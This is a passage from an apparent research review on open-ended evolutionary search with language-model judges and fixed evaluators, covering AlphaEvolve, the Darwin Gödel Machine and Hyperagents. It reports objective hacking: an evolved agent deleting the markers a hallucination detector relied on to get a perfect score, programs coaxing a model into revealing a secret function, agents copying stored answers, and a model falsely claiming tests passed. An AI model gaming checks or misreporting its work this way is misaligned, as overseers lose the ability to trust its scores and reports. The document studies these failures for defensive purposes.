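By the model's own scores, the method beat every alternative. A blind human study gave a closer result, although the raters were co-authors and colleagues. They rated the quality of selected texts and sorted them into categories, and a combined score rewarded sets with good texts in every category:

| Method | Human quality rating | Human score for quality and diversity | Agreement between people and model |
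|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hand-written examples, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 | 80% |
| Growing pool of examples, no selection | 3.30 | 0.606 | 73% |
| Selection on the model's quality score | 3.53 | 0.650 | 63% |
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 | 0.772 | 83% |

For texts from the full method, people agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other. But that method had only a tiny lead over reusing three good examples, and people liked the texts produced from the examples more. Selecting only for the model's quality score was slightly better than not selecting at all, but the gain was far too small to make up for losing the fixed examples.

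In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems, which were sorted into a grid of five genres by five tones. The search scored 130 for quality and diversity, compared with 76 for 200 unguided poems, but it left some niches empty, including limericks. Telling GPT-4 which genre and tone to write next solved this. However, asking directly for a poem of that genre and tone, with no parent poem, scored about as well, which raised the question of what evolution added. With an older version of GPT-4, evolution did better than direct requests. Evolution also let each poem keep some of its parent's imagery, which may matter to a writer who wants to develop a particular idea.

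### Whose preferences select?

A designer can describe a target to a language model in ordinary words, which is much easier than writing a reward function. But preferences the model acquired in training determine anything the description leaves open. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the hero was the spy or the politician, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which a writer would care about but nobody had mentioned.

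*OMNI* steers toward what people typically find interesting, but a designer may want something most people find dull. This mismatch is a bigger risk when one model does several jobs. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that uses the same general-purpose model as its "scientist" and as the judge of some tasks. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, among other criteria, and require a yes or no. They give no weights, so the balance between criteria depends on the model's habits. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop one technology, one with a free research community and one with a central agency that controls what everyone works on. They think the agency would be so restrictive that progress would suffer. A search in which a single model approves every task has a similar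 bottleneck.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) describes MADE, a system that breaks a vague request into smaller requirements and gives these to the judge. This is meant to make the judge's verdicts consistent and relevant to the task. The designer can also read and correct the requirements before the search starts. However, a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

There is also evidence that a carefully instructed model can match specialists as a judge. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that modify themselves, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with PhD students with safety expertise in judging whether the agents' behaviour was safe in the same cases. In one experiment, the model and the students disagreed on at most 2 of 40 cases for each agent. In another, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for one agent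 and 0.82 for the other. These results support using models as judges, but they come from a test set, where no search had been selecting candidates that the judge rated highly.

### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Selection makes small error rates more harmful. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. The judge is right about 98% of the time, but it accepts about 10 good candidates and 20 bad ones, so two-thirds of the accepted candidates are mistakes. The accepted candidates become parents, and if the children of the bad ones inherit whatever misled the judge, the share of mistakes grows with each generation.

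Bradley and colleagues suspect that something like this happened to their stories. The model's quality scores mostly tracked human ratings, but the correlation dropped for texts scoring between 0.995 and 1, which the search is most likely to keep. This pattern fits objective hacking, though it could also mean that the model can't distinguish between very good texts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a plainer case in a system that improves its own agents. One rewrite added nothing of substance but scored higher because it matched the judge's phrasing. The agent needed no tools and broke no rules to do this. In the same project, agents also found stored answer files and copied them, a form of cheating that also works on evaluators written in code. The researchers noticed because the agents passed a test case that should have been impossible to pass. Designers could plant such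 cases on purpose to catch copied answers, but they probably wouldn't catch empty phrases that a judge likes.

Measuring how quickly a search drifts away from real quality is difficult. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) sets up a suitable test with computer programs. Half of a program's score comes from tests that the search can use, and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. A second set of tests stays hidden. A program has diverged if it scores at least 0.8 but fails the hidden tests. If it passes all the visible tests, it needs only 0.6 from the judge to reach that score. The experiment's admission rule then excluded all four tasks, one because it was too easy for divergence to appear and the other three because their hidden tests were too coarse to detect it.

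Better models may be more reliable judges. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, found that GPT-5 wrongly accused only one solution of cheating and missed no known cheating when the problem was unambiguous. But many judges missed cheating on a problem that contained an incorrect test. *EvilGenie* also predicts that larger code bases will be harder to judge, and cites work in which judges did much worse on them. So the best results come from short problems with clear answers, where a designer least needs a model's judgement.

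Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models, in the hope that a candidate overrated by one won't be overrated by the others. This works only to the extent that the models' errors are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to break down once a system optimizes against it, and propose correcting it with new human ratings as needed. Their system optimizes fairly weakly against the judge, since it doesn't train the task generator to score well with it. That is a good reason to keep the generator and the judge separate, but a long evolutionary search can optimize against the judge even without training.

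### Judging what nobody has seen before

An open-ended search should eventually produce things unlike anything in the training data of the model that judges them. Faldor and colleagues hope that the model can still judge these well if it can see the growing archive of earlier discoveries. They looked online for the environments their system had created and didn't find them, but they leave it to future work to determine how far the model's judgements generalize.

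A judge can fail well before that point. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose instructions researchers had tuned on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. The tuning sample was too narrow even for existing software, and an open-ended search will eventually produce candidates unlike those in any fixed sample.

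The usual answer is to update the judge during the run. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing their full method, which keeps collecting similarity judgements on newly found candidates, with a version that learns its descriptor once from random candidates. On the robot arm, updating raised the score for all solutions from 54.5 to 72.5. In the maze, it raised this score from 35.6 to 42.0, but the final archive was no better.

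*JET* (2026) evolves the judge itself, then uses it to guide the evolution of agent programs. On partly completed tasks, the evolved judge's reward predictions had 23.4% less error than those of a judge with fixed instructions on one set of attempts, and 24.7% less on another. It was less likely to undervalue partial progress, which helps a search that depends on stepping stones. However, the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. If the lowest reward is zero, any error in judging a complete failure is an overestimate, and a search can exploit overestimates.

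Much of what the evolved judge had learned was in ordinary code. Running that code without a language model gave an average error of 0.115, compared with 0.117 for the full judge. This code is easier to inspect than a model's preferences, so a designer may be able to check how the judge's standard has changed during a run.

### What people still have to understand

Updating a judge with human feedback assumes that people can still tell which candidates are good. Hughes and colleagues hold that people must understand a search to guide it, and their definition of open-endedness helps explain how people can lose that understanding. They imagine someone reading ever more advanced Wikipedia articles. Each article prepares the reader for the next until the reader's memory is full. After that, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder, no matter how many articles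 they have read. The articles are still new, but the reader is no longer learning from them.

An AI system with a larger memory could keep learning from the same sequence after people had lost track, so it would still count the search as open-ended. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers where safety is concerned. The number of tasks that OMNI-EPIC's model judged interesting was still rising when its runs ended, but this doesn't show that people would learn anything from those tasks. Enhanced POET's count of new courses has the same limitation.

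People can check the tasks in OMNI-EPIC more easily than the output of many systems, because every task has a description in plain language. The maze trails in Woolley and Stanley's study were even easier to check. A search over long proofs or large programs would need some other form of summary, and a person who relies on a model's summary also relies on that model's judgement.

Hughes and colleagues also want the system to show people unexpected artifacts. Most of the filters described here work against this aim, since they remove whatever a model rates as uninteresting, possibly before anyone sees it. The Novelty button comes closer to this aim because it fills the first screen with the most unusual behaviours and lets the user choose.

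The definition of open-endedness suggests a more general method. A program could predict each new artifact from those a person has already studied, and flag the ones it predicts worst. Random noise would rank near the top, so the program would also have to check whether studying an artifact makes later ones easier to predict. The designer could then use a limited number of choices on artifacts that are both surprising and worth learning from. But the program would need a good model of what that person understands, and people would have to keep checking the model against what surprises them.

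## Evolving programs and agents against a fixed evaluator

A search can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, but a short program can score some results without a judge. For example, it can count the edges of a graph, check that no two circles overlap, or run a test suite on software. A search has a fixed evaluator if such a program does all the scoring and doesn't change during a run. Steering the search then seems about as simple as writing a reward function for an RL agent.

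### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, is an early example. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts it among the first systems to get results on open mathematical problems with a language model. FunSearch evolved programs that construct large cap sets, which are sets of points in a finite space with no three in a line, and beat the best known bounds. It also found better rules for bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible.

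AlphaEvolve is its successor. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems and compared the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines in parallel |
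| Calls to a language model | Millions | Thousands |
| What the model sees | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions with detailed context and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

Both systems evolve programs instead of mathematical objects. Many elegant objects have a short description in code, while most mediocre ones don't, so a search through programs tends to avoid the mediocre ones. But a call to a language model takes far more computation than testing one graph, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for an object. The user supplies a few simple programs, an evaluator and a prompt that may include advice, and the usual loop of selection and mutation begins. The evaluator gives each new program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and the program's score is the score of the best object it finds.

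One call to the model can thus lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that explore broadly may do well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments may replace them later, even though the user never changes the evaluator.

In another mode, the evolved program must build an object of any requested size, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over many sizes. This is harder, but people can learn more from a general construction than from a single record-setting object.

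AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. For example, in 11 dimensions it arranged 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size so that all touch it and none overlap, one more than the previous record. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

### What expert hints changed

The prompt influences which programs the model writes, and the evaluator then determines which survive. Georgiev and colleagues ran several problems with and without a hint, which gives some idea of how well a designer can steer what the model writes.

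One problem was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total stays between −2 and 2, whether one adds every term, every second term, every third term, or terms at any other regular spacing. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. In a new run, the researchers suggested sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so, meaning roughly that the sign at position 15 is the product of the signs at positions 3 and 5. AlphaEvolve then reached 380 in the same amount of time.

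The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, but the longest exactly multiplicative one has only 344. The hint therefore led the search toward a region that is easy to explore but probably doesn't contain the best answer. Georgiev and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve tries to get the most out of any advice while keeping to the advice's general idea, so a mediocre hint may limit a search.

Another problem concerns difference bases. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference base for the numbers 1 to 6 because each of them is the difference between two members of the set. The aim is to cover a long range with few members, so the score is the number of members squared, divided by the length of the range, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The record was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it alone, but reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known family of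 sets.

The most surprising hint gave AlphaEvolve a target but no method. A Nikodym set in a finite plane of q² points is a set such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to find a small set, which means leaving out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a small fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found several that left out about the full number. If q is 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000.

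It is unclear why this worked. The figure may have led the model to relevant mathematics, or kept it from refining poor constructions. The comparisons seem to rest on very few runs, so chance may explain part of the gains. But they are consistent with the researchers' experience that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it.

Hints aren't always necessary. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from about 1.060 to 1.1219 without hints. On a closely related problem, also without hints, it reached only about 1.21, short of the 1.2715 that a known construction gives.

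In one small test where the prompt and the evaluator disagreed, AlphaEvolve's search produced what the evaluator measured, and the conflicting instruction in the prompt made little difference. The test used a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. For n = 36, an easy construction uses 70 tiles, but the best uses 45. The prompt told AlphaEvolve to find a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

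LoongFlow, another system that evolves programs, goes further in directing variation. Its language model plans a change, carries it out, and summarizes the result to inform later plans. Planning can make useful mutations more common, but the evaluator still determines which survive.

### Exploited evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues also describe several cases of objective hacking. In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function with a high score on a certain integral. The evaluator estimated the integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a very irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The researchers say they would now allow only simple step functions, for which such errors are easier to avoid.

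The second case involved a mistake in the scoring rule. AlphaEvolve had to find 100 graphs showing how few triangles a graph can have for a given number of edges. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area under the lines. Smaller areas scored better. But the true boundary consists of arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it, through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that these lines cut off as much area as possible. The researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds for all graphs, and the search then converged to the correct answer.

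They noticed the mistake because AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the proven minimum. An open problem has no proven minimum, so a similar mistake could look like a discovery until someone checks it by other means.

In the third case, the evaluator relied on a language model. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to put simple questions to a cheap model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. They eventually found ways of asking that made the model reveal it, and the best programs just got better at doing this. The researchers then restricted the model to answering yes or no. This closed the loophole, but the model often answered wrongly, so the evaluator was still unreliable.

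An exact program may therefore not correctly measure what the designer wants. Its advantage over a judge with vague preferences is that someone can usually find the error and fix it. In the first two cases, the researchers could say exactly why the score was wrong. A written target also made the failure easier to diagnose in the CoinRun and model-file cases in RL.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve problems separate from the search itself, while the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that edit their own code, so a better agent may also be better at producing the next one. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

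The first agent is a simple program built around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model itself never changes. A run repeats these steps:

1. Select parents from the archive.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to a copy of its own code.
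4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The second step is a planned mutation. The selection rule in the first step balances an agent's score against the number of children it already has. If agent i solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ children that can still edit code, its weight is

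wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

and its probability of selection is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the search picks the first about ten times as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equal.

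Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Later coding agents have made these scores history. What still matters is how the full system compared with versions that lacked one of its parts:

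| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always continuing from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement, with the first agent making all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always using the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the search made no progress on Polyglot and very little on SWE-bench, because one bad change could damage the agent that had to make all later changes. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

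These comparisons have limits. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. The gap between the full system and the greedy version on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Gupta and colleagues compared many archive settings on mathematical problems and found none that reliably beat greedy search.

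The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so the agents might have improved at the tests without becoming better programmers. Zhang and colleagues looked through the changes and found no memorized answers. They also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Some gains depended on the underlying model, however. When either of two Claude models replaced the model used for testing during the Polyglot run, the evolved agent beat the first agent by less than two percentage points.

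### A perfect score for defeating the measurement

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the same system to a safety problem. When the agent's language model had a very long history to read, it sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up the output. In one case it reported that a set of tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers wanted agents that prevented such hallucinations.

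Each agent attempted only three tasks, on the assumption that an agent that hallucinates on one task will probably do so on others. Whenever the agent really used a tool, the software added special markers to the record. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the evaluator counted a hallucination. Each task was worth up to 1 point for avoiding hallucinations. An agent that had no hallucinations could earn another point for using tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

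The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two notable agents. One scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors first improved how they recorded tool use, and later versions tried ways of handling made-up tool calls, such as deleting them from the output. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them, which hid the hallucination problem from the evaluator without solving it.

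The selection formula distinguishes these two agents only by their scores and numbers of children. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they converted the 0-to-2 score to the formula's 0-to-1 scale. If they halved it and neither agent has children, the honest agent gets a weight of 0.966 and the cheating agent 0.993, so the search would be about 3% more likely to pick the cheating agent. The gap is small because the formula gives similar weights to very high scores. Having one working child would have a much larger effect, since it would halve an agent's weight.

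The cheating agent has a far greater advantage over ordinary honest agents. An agent that scores 0.67 out of 2 gets a weight of 0.161, so the search would pick the cheating agent about six times as often. The cheating agent's children would start from code without the markers and could inherit its perfect score, even if they hallucinated just as much as the first agent.

The published rule allows only agents with a score below the maximum to become parents. It would exclude the cheating agent, but only because a perfect score apparently leaves nothing to improve. If the same trick failed on one task and the agent scored 1.67 in total, it would be eligible and get the same weight as the honest agent.

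Zhang and colleagues had hidden the functions that check for hallucinations from the agents during self-modification. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them helped but was not enough, because the markers were still in code that the agent could edit. This suggests keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach as well, for example by having the surrounding system record every tool call. They did not test this, though they do suggest an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

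The cheating agent changed the information that reached the evaluator, so even a flawless scoring formula would have returned the wrong score. In AlphaEvolve's case, the programs gave unusual inputs to a flawed evaluator, and a better formula solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. Because the archive records every change, they could trace the perfect score to the edit that produced it. Researchers can use this record to find and remove a flawed lineage, but they first have to suspect the score.

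### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well may still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from the Saudi university KAUST, therefore evaluates each agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as a way to approximate the ideal of the Gödel machine.

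*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a search that uses Thompson sampling to choose which clade to expand. Because each clade's success rate is uncertain, the method draws a plausible rate at random for each one, based on its results so far, and expands the clade with the highest draw.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks, but its clade has solved only 20 of 100 tasks. Agent B solves 40%, and its clade has solved 45 of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A if both had the same number of children, while clade scoring would nearly always favour B. A third clade that has solved 2 of 4 tasks might have a true success rate of 20% or 80%, so it will sometimes get the highest draw. The search therefore keeps testing young lineages without picking parents entirely at random.

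An accompanying theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true metaproductivity could simulate the Gödel machine. This supports using metaproductivity as the measure, but a real search has only estimates from finished tests, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular run will succeed.

Clade scoring gives an agent credit for what its descendants achieve, which makes it a better way to recognize stepping stones, but it doesn't make the underlying target more accurate. If an agent disables a detector and its descendants inherit the change, they will all score well and the whole clade will look productive. Clade scoring could then favor the cheat more strongly than a single test would.

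### An editable improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit its tools and prompts, but not the step in which a separate model decides what to improve. That step is designed for coding. The system also relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding usually gets better at modifying its own code, which isn't true of other skills, such as writing poems.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which performs the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent itself. The search keeps an archive and selects parents much as before.

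The researchers evolved hyperagents on two kinds of task at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Each version had five runs of 100 iterations, and the table gives median scores on tasks kept out of the search:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
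| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every other evolved version except the one customized by hand. In paper review, the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement from zero came from learning the right format.

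The robot task also tested a change of target. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, without further training, they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The best hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from the customized version often got it only to stand tall. A search for good reward designers can therefore produce agents that follow a new instruction, which is a useful way to direct them. But the researchers changed the target after the search had ended, so the test doesn't show whether the search itself could be redirected.

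They then moved the evolved meta agents to a new field, grading solutions to difficult mathematical problems. With the meta agent held fixed, 50 iterations raised the median score by 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The system had evidently learned something general about making improvements. The transferred improvements mattered less in longer runs where the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 iterations, hyperagents that started with them scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, not a significant difference.

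Some of what the meta agents had learned is easy to read. One wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it observed that the latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection, and set a target of rejecting 55% to 65%. The evaluator scored only the accuracy of the decisions, so the agent had chosen the rejection target itself as a way to improve accuracy. This target was reasonable and visible, but once a system can write its own intermediate targets, the designer has to check those as well as the evaluator.

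Letting an agent edit its own improvement procedure also weakens one of the designer's ways to steer the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt is fixed, so its instruction to seek only general improvements remains for the whole run. A hyperagent can rewrite such an instruction, so it may disappear unless it also helps the agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in containers without general internet access, limited their resources, and recorded their prompts, actions and code changes. The agents couldn't see the final test tasks. The researchers point out that hiding these tasks keeps the test answers from leaking but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can check them.

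### Does a fixed evaluator end open-endedness?

Each of these systems keeps some parts out of the search's control:

| System | What the search can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve or search for solutions to a problem | Evaluator and evolutionary loop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Language models, diagnosis step, benchmark, parent selection and archive rules |
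| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agents' code | The clade measure and the rule for choosing which agents to expand |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | Language models, tasks, evaluation and parent selection |

A fixed evaluator makes it easy to specify a target that a program can measure. AlphaEvolve's improved constructions and the coding agents' gains on a second benchmark show that evolved programs and agents also move toward that target. These systems come close to RL agents in both respects, and like RL agents, they tend to exploit a faulty measure.

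Less is known about changing the target. Georgiev and colleagues often revised a prompt or an evaluator, but generally describe starting a new experiment afterwards. Reusing an archive could be cheaper than starting over. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, and testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Testing all of those agents on a new benchmark at a similar cost per agent would come to about $14,000, compared with $22,000 for the original run. Nobody has yet reported whether the old agents would be good starting points for a new target.

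Whether a search keeps producing novelty depends on how much the evaluator leaves to discover. On one famous hypergraph problem, AlphaEvolve found the best known construction, typically within one step, and then found nothing better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule would end the search if every agent in the archive reached a perfect score, because none would be eligible as a parent.

But a fixed evaluator doesn't rule out open-endedness unless its supply of problems is limited. AlphaGo's objective was also fixed, and its play kept surprising professionals. Because it played against itself, its opponent improved whenever it did, so it kept facing new problems. Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches is a theoretical example of the same effect. A benchmark of 60 programming tasks, however, doesn't become harder as the agents improve.

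People can also supply the new problems. AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets began with complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The four researchers simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction, which led one of them, Terence Tao, to write a separate paper. The search produced something experts found new and could learn from, as Hughes and colleagues' definition requires. But people chose this problem and all the others, and much of the variety in the results came from the new evaluators they kept writing.

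Zhang and colleagues list the fixed set of tasks as a limitation of hyperagents and suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. They also report preliminary experiments in which a hyperagent could change how it selects parents. Both changes might keep a search going longer, but they would give the search control over parts of the system that a designer now uses to steer it. The evaluator is the riskiest part to hand over, since one agent raised its score by interfering with the measurement even when it couldn't edit the evaluator.

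## How predictably evolving populations respond to selection

Someone who changes the incentives of an evolutionary search needs some idea of the effect. Animal and plant breeders faced this problem long before programmers did, and they have an equation that predicts the effect of selection over a single generation.

### Predicting the next generation

The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

Here R is the response to selection (not a reward), the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. The heritability h² is the fraction of the trait's variation that parents pass on to their offspring.

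Suppose the robots in a population walk 3 metres on average, and a designer breeds from robots that average 5 metres, so S is 2 metres. If h² is 0.4, the next generation should average 3.8 metres. If the best robots walked farther only by luck, h² is 0 and the next generation should still average 3 metres.

Selection on one trait usually moves others as well. For several traits the equation becomes

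Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average, and β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. G is a table of genetic variation. Its diagonal entries give the variation in each trait, and its other entries give how much each pair of traits varies together.

If speed is the first trait and body weight the second, with G = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and β = (0.4, 0), then speed changes by 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 and weight by 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.2. The robots get heavier even though selection acts only on speed, because the genes that make them faster also tend to make them heavier. Biologists call this a correlated response.

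A designer who knows G can also calculate the selection pressure needed to produce a wanted change, using β = G⁻¹Δz. To raise speed by 0.4 and leave weight unchanged, β has to be about (0.53, −0.27), which means selecting harder for speed and also selecting against weight. Designers of open-ended searches would like to be able to make this kind of calculation.

### Where the equation stops working

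The accuracy of the calculated β depends on how accurately the designer knows G. If the covariance between speed and weight has changed from 0.5 to −0.5 since the designer measured it, the same β raises speed by 0.67 and lowers weight by 0.53.

G tends to change slowly when many genes each have a small effect. In a search over programs, however, one edit can change everything a program does. Edits written by a language model aren't small random changes either, and experiments with AlphaEvolve showed that a hint in the prompt can alter which variations appear at all.

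β can be just as unstable. In novelty search, a behaviour scores lower as more candidates share it. In POET, each new obstacle course changes which gaits are useful.

The equation also predicts an average, while an open-ended search often depends on one unusual candidate. The hopping robot that led to a runner would barely have changed its generation's average.

The most serious problem is that Δz and β list only traits chosen in advance, while an open-ended search should produce traits outside those lists. The equation may therefore work over short stretches if the designer keeps measuring, but it can't be used to predict how long those stretches will be. To find that out, researchers have had to run evolution more than once.

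### Rerunning digital evolution

In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam describe 19 runs of Cosmos, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves. The programs live on a 40-by-40 grid and must collect energy to execute their instructions. There is no fitness score, so programs spread only by copying themselves faster or surviving longer. Each run started from the same 64 programs and lasted 300,000 time steps. The runs differed only in the seed of the random number generator.

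Some measures, such as the age at which programs died, showed no trend in any run. Others, including program length and the variety of programs, did change. Taylor and Hallam took ten readings of these from each run and compared the runs in 171 pairs. They estimate that each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others.

They then compared how much each measure changed from one reading to the next. Almost no pairs differed, and none did under a stricter test. The runs apparently changed in much the same way, but small differences added up. Similarly, if two people each take 100 steps and toss a coin before each one to decide whether to go forward or back, they end up about 11 steps apart on average. But with only ten readings per run, the test could have missed real differences in the rate of change.

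Taylor and Hallam therefore recommend doing nine runs in total. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of matching the original, all eight reruns will match it no more than about 4% of the time. Many of the comparisons of archives and agents in earlier sections used three or five runs. If those systems vary as much as Cosmos does, three runs have a 44% chance of all looking alike and five have a 20% chance. Taylor and Hallam expect this recommendation to hold for similar artificial worlds but warn that chance may play a different role where organisms interact more.

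Conditions in Cosmos stayed the same throughout. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami moved populations of digital organisms from an environment they had adapted to into a new one. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. This effect was stronger when the two environments were similar than when they were very different.

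This suggests that a drastic change in incentives may have a more predictable result than a slight one, which is a little surprising for a designer. After a slight change, populations can keep their old ways of doing things, which differ between populations.

*Replaying Life's Virtual Tape* (Bundy, 2021) describes evolution as a mixture of adaptation, chance and history, whose shares differ between traits. In digital organisms, genome length has depended mostly on history and chance, while all three have contributed to fitness. A designer can therefore expect more control over traits under strong selection than over those under very weak selection.

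### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest experiment of this kind uses *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews it along with 50 other laboratory studies. The experiment began in 1988, when researchers founded 12 populations from a single clone. The bacteria live in flasks with little glucose, and by the time of the review they had evolved for more than 65,000 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive.

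All 12 populations evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes, though rarely at the same position within a gene. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Most of the 12 ended up about equally fit in the flasks, but their fitness varied considerably on other nutrients.

Blount and colleagues find that, across many of the studies, outcomes are most repeatable for overall fitness, less so for the traits behind it, and least for the underlying genes. Populations can also diverge sharply. In one experiment, five populations of algae evolving under raised carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways.

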